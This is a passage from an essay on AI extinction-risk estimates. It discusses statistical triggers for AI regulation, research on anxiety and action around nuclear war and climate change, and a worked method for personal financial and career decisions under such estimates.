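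A trigger for AI would have to be based on a far shorter record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has become dangerous in a particular way, and a test detects the danger 90% of the time when it is present but gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. When the test sets off the law, the chance that the danger is real is only 50%. That is still five times the original chance, so by the threshold rule it justifies a response five times as costly. A 50% chance might justify compulsory outside testing or a halt of a few weeks, but a ban lasting years would need stronger evidence.

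Politicians can also weaken or repeal an automatic trigger. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which set yearly limits on the US budget deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. Congress relaxed the limits in 1987, when severe cuts looked likely, and replaced the system in 1990. Lawmakers would face similar pressure to relax an AI law once it stopped a profitable model, especially if a Chinese rival was close behind.

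Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by starting with a mild response and making it stricter only if further tests confirm the danger. It also matters who measures, since results near a threshold are easy to dispute. An independent agency using a method fixed in advance could settle the result faster than a company and its critics could, if the law gave it access to the company's data.

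## What individuals can do with a frightening estimate

Congress and the AI companies may take years to agree on limits. In the meantime, anyone who believes Hubinger's estimate has to decide whether to change their own life.

Most people faced with such a danger change nothing. In the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and most Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of these beliefs. In polls, 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone wrote to a representative, joined a group or signed a petition.

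Some people make drastic choices based on a weak estimate. The American preacher Harold Camping predicted that Judgement Day would come on 21 May 2011, and one follower spent $140,000 of savings on advertisements to warn others. Shortly before then, the economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and up to $500 four weeks later. Nearly all of them took the $5. They acted consistently with their belief but had no good evidence for it. The evidence about AI is much better, but someone who empties a pension after reading one viral post hasn't examined it.

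### Fatalism and burnout

People who treat a very high risk as a certainty can become fatalistic and think that nothing anyone does will affect the outcome. But a policy that lowers the risk of extinction from 90% to 89% saves as many lives in expectation as one that lowers it from 10% to 9%. A high estimate is a reason to do less only if it is high because the problem looks too hard to solve.

Rodriguez (2026), who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, copes by planning for the scenarios in which effort could help. This is sound, because a choice makes no difference in scenarios that are safe or doomed whatever anyone does. But it becomes wishful thinking when a plan depends on several lucky assumptions. If a plan needs five independent assumptions to hold, each with a 50% chance, all five will hold only about 3% of the time.

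People who work on these problems often wear themselves out. For an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, a team led by Spencer Greenberg, who writes about self-improvement, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Of those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% reported some burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

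This evidence is weak because only 60 to 110 people answered each question, they chose to take part, the published figures don't separate AI safety from the other causes, and the survey had no comparison group. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. Much of the strain in AI safety may therefore come from ambitious, insecure jobs rather than from thinking about extinction.

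*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an account of a summer residency in 2026, supports both explanations. A programme manager told its author that the moral stakes make it hard to stop working, even for people who don't work especially long hours. The author also describes unclear instructions from senior colleagues, and residents who worked, ate and lived with other people in the field.

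Individual accounts show how severe the distress can be. In a conversation with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients in AI safety, Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, recalls crying every few days for about two months once the danger felt real. Ivanov describes people whose anxiety stops them from working, which then makes them more anxious. Both men call themselves "doomers", and a therapist mostly meets people who are struggling, so we can't tell from their accounts how common such reactions are.

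### Whether anxiety leads to action

Researchers know more about anxiety over climate change. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and action. With a correlation of this size, about 58% of the more anxious half of people would be in the more active half, compared with 42% of the less anxious half. The correlation was 0.36 for public action such as activism, and 0.22 for private action such as saving energy.

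The correlation varies widely around the average. The analysis estimated that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups more anxious people may do less. The evidence is also mixed on whether very high anxiety weakens the link.

Most of the studies measured anxiety and action at the same time, so they can't show which caused the other. *Examining the relationship between ecological anxiety and pro-environmental behavior* suggests that taking action might increase anxiety by reminding people how little one person can do. People may not need to feel dread to act. In British data, *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people who were more concerned about the climate took more action, and that anxiety accounted for only part of this link.

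People with more climate anxiety also tend to have lower wellbeing. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) found a correlation of −0.30 across 25 studies. That is slightly stronger than the average link between anxiety and action, so making people more anxious looks like a poor way to get them to act.

Whether frightened people act or withdraw seems to depend on their sense of efficacy. Innocenti, Santarelli and colleagues surveyed 394 people in Italy for *How Can Climate Change Anxiety Induce Both Pro-Environmental Behaviours and Eco-Paralysis?* (2023). More anxious people tended to do more for the environment, but they also tended to have less confidence in their own abilities, and people with less confidence did less.

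Research on nuclear war found a similar pattern. According to Fiske, antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed that citizens could prevent it, but not that anyone would survive it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that people could survive a nuclear war but not that citizens could prevent one. Each group worked on the part of the problem it thought it could affect. These studies are also correlational, though, so the activists' confidence may have come partly from their activism. Later research hasn't settled the matter. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 relevant articles published since the Cold War, many of them scattered, one-off studies.

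Hope that depends on a single campaign may not last. *Scared stiff* (1986), an article for peace activists in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes how someone interrupted a speech on the effects of a nuclear explosion to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" In 1982, millions of people found an answer in the campaign for a nuclear freeze. By 1985, many of them had lost hope in it, and some had stopped doing anything.

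### A method for personal decisions

Someone with a frightening estimate can work through their own decisions in five steps, which gives them something definite to do. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, but each step guards against a particular mistake.

1. Write the estimate as a range, and say exactly what event it covers.
2. List the decisions it could affect. Most daily choices won't be on the list.
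3. Sort them by how hard they would be to reverse.
4. Prefer choices that work out well whether the upheaval comes soon, late or never.
5. Set a date for reviewing the estimate, and write down what would raise or lower it.

A 30-year-old accountant in the United States might think there is a 30% chance that AI will cause an upheaval within five years. She is wondering whether to stop saving for retirement, start a degree, or leave her job to work on AI safety.

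She first writes her range as 10% to 50%. Then she notices that "upheaval" covers events with opposite implications for her savings. They will be useless if AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich, but she will need them more than ever if AI takes her job. She puts the chance of losing her job at 20% and the chance that her savings become useless at 10%.

Retirement is 35 years away, so she also has to consider what might happen after the first five. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the money will be useless by the time she is 65. If her investments would otherwise grow by 5% a year after inflation, a dollar saved now becomes 1.05³⁵, or $5.52. Multiplying by 0.7 gives an expected $3.86, equivalent to a return of 3.9% a year without that risk. At a 50% chance, the equivalent return is 2.9%. She might reasonably save a little less, but she has no good reason to stop. If she skipped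 saving $5,000 a year for five years and no upheaval came, she would have about $125,000 less at 65.

The chance of losing her job is a reason to change where she keeps the money. Americans usually pay a 10% penalty, plus tax, if they withdraw money from a retirement account before age 59½. So she pays in only enough to get her employer's full contribution and keeps the rest where she can reach it, until she has enough to live on for at least six months.

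The degree would take three years of evening study, cost $60,000 and raise her pay by $15,000 a year. If an upheaval made it worthless after five years, she would have earned only $30,000 from it and lost $30,000 overall. If it kept its value until she was 65, she would gain $420,000. With a 30% chance of upheaval, the expected gain is

0.3 × (−$30,000) + 0.7 × $420,000 = $285,000.

Even at 50%, the expected gain is $195,000. But AI might make the degree worthless gradually, without an upheaval. If the extra pay lasted only until the tenth year, the expected gain would fall to $22,500 at 30% and $7,500 at 50%, which is little reward for three years of evenings. So her decision depends less on the chance of a sudden upheaval than on how long employers will pay for the skill. She can limit the loss by choosing a course she pays for one term at a time.

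She can test the career move with little risk by applying before she resigns. AI safety organisations need accountants too, and a job that uses her profession would keep her employable if the danger turned out to be small. The chance of an early upheaval is a reason to apply this year rather than in three years, but not to resign first. A trial can also save someone from a much larger mistake. One person at the residency had arrived fairly sure of making a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path.

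| Decision | How easily she can undo it | If she puts upheaval at 10% | If she puts it at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a job in AI safety | Easily | Yes | Yes, soon |
| Start the degree, paying by term | Fairly easily | Yes, if the skill should last ten years | Only if it should last much longer |
| Stop saving for retirement | Only by saving more later | No | No |
| Resign without a new job | With difficulty | No | No |

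For three of the four decisions, she would do much the same at either end of her range. She can stop worrying about whether 30% is exactly right and spend the time finding out what employers expect from the degree.

In six months she will review her estimate of how likely she is to lose her job. If her firm has stopped hiring junior accountants because AI does their work, she will raise the estimate, and if hiring has stayed normal she will lower it. Until then she doesn't need to read AI news every evening.

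Some choices have no safe default. Rodriguez mentions people who wonder whether to delay having children or not have them at all. A two-year delay usually leaves the choice open at 30 but may not at 40, so for an older person, waiting for clearer evidence can amount to deciding not to have children.

### What one person can change

A person who isn't suited to working on AI safety can donate to support someone who is. Donations are also easier to stop than a career, so they suit people who are unsure of their estimate.

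Contacting a legislator takes a few minutes and can work. In an experiment published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Companies spend far more on lobbying over AI than anyone spends on lobbying over bullying, so calls about AI will probably have a smaller effect.

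Most people risk little by speaking openly, and doing so may encourage worried colleagues to do the same. Employees of AI companies risk more, but they can also refuse to take part. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies continued the work, so the refusal changed Google's conduct more than the military's capabilities.

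The usual argument for making a large personal effort is that the stakes are enormous. If someone's career lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 expected lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 8,000 lives through them would cost about $40 million.

But people may greatly overestimate their influence. Suppose 10,000 people work on the problem and together lower the risk by five percentage points. The average contribution is then a reduction of five in a million, or 40,000 expected lives saved. Someone who expects to lower the risk by one in a thousand expects to contribute 200 times the average.

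Even the average overstates most people's impact. If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone 95% as good, a new employee adds only a twentieth of the average, or 2,000 lives. The work might also do harm, for example by helping a company build dangerous models faster. If it has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit falls to a tenth of that, or 200 lives. That would still justify a career. But at 50% the expected benefit is zero, and few people can tell 50% from 55% when judging their own work. Looking for work that is clearly helpful therefore makes more sense than working longer hours on something doubtful.

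Some philosophers deny that a large enough benefit always creates a duty. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought it wrong to treat George's convictions as just one more item in the calculation. In 1982 Samuel Scheffler argued more generally that people may give their own projects and relationships extra weight.

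These arguments justify doing less than the maximum, but not doing nothing. A parent who has promised to be home for dinner can usually keep the promise and still phone a legislator. Someone asked to build a system they think could kill everyone has a stronger reason to refuse than someone who merely works in the same industry.

### Ways of bearing the knowledge

Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people are taking their worries about AI to therapists. People who work on the problem have also developed their own advice.

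Nate Soares, whose book on extinction was the subject of the Harvard event, earlier wrote the essay series *Replacing Guilt*. He advises readers to stop driving themselves with thoughts of what they "should" do and to ask what they want to protect. He also suggests that they stop letting the state of the world determine their mood, since grimness is useful in a short emergency but not for years. Many readers say the essays helped them, but nobody has tested this in a controlled study.

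Greenberg gives similar advice. He asks people to imagine a dial that controls their fear and decide where to set it. Rodriguez would turn it far down, though not to zero. Greenberg also recommends acceptance, by which he means acting on the facts instead of mentally fighting them. For example, a patient might accept poor odds and do everything possible to improve them.

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* offers action as a remedy for hopelessness. Some people in Greenberg's survey said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. But PauseAI is recruiting volunteers, so it has an interest in recommending action, and the climate studies can't rule out that action makes some people more anxious.

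Ordinary therapy has much better evidence, though not for fear of AI. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), people learn to notice and change the thoughts and habits that maintain their distress. A 2016 meta-analysis by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues found that CBT reduced generalised anxiety by about 0.8 standard deviations. Most of the trials compared patients with people on a waiting list, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

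A common CBT exercise is to weigh the evidence for a frightening thought. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have already studied AI risk and concluded that the danger is real. Research on people who fear their cancer will return, which is also a realistic fear, gives his view some support. A 2019 meta-analysis by Nina Tauber and colleagues found that psychological treatment reduced this fear by about a third of a standard deviation. Newer forms of CBT, which try to change how people respond to their worries, reduced it by 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for traditional forms, which challenge the content of those worries. But someone who got their estimate from a headline should probably check the evidence first.

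Anxiety about a real threat can be healthy. For *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*, Dunne (2025) interviewed Clara Kühner, whose team combined 94 studies of the subject. Kühner considers climate anxiety a normal, healthy reaction and would like people to have more ways to turn it into action. But Kühner says people need professional help when it disturbs their sleep or daily life.
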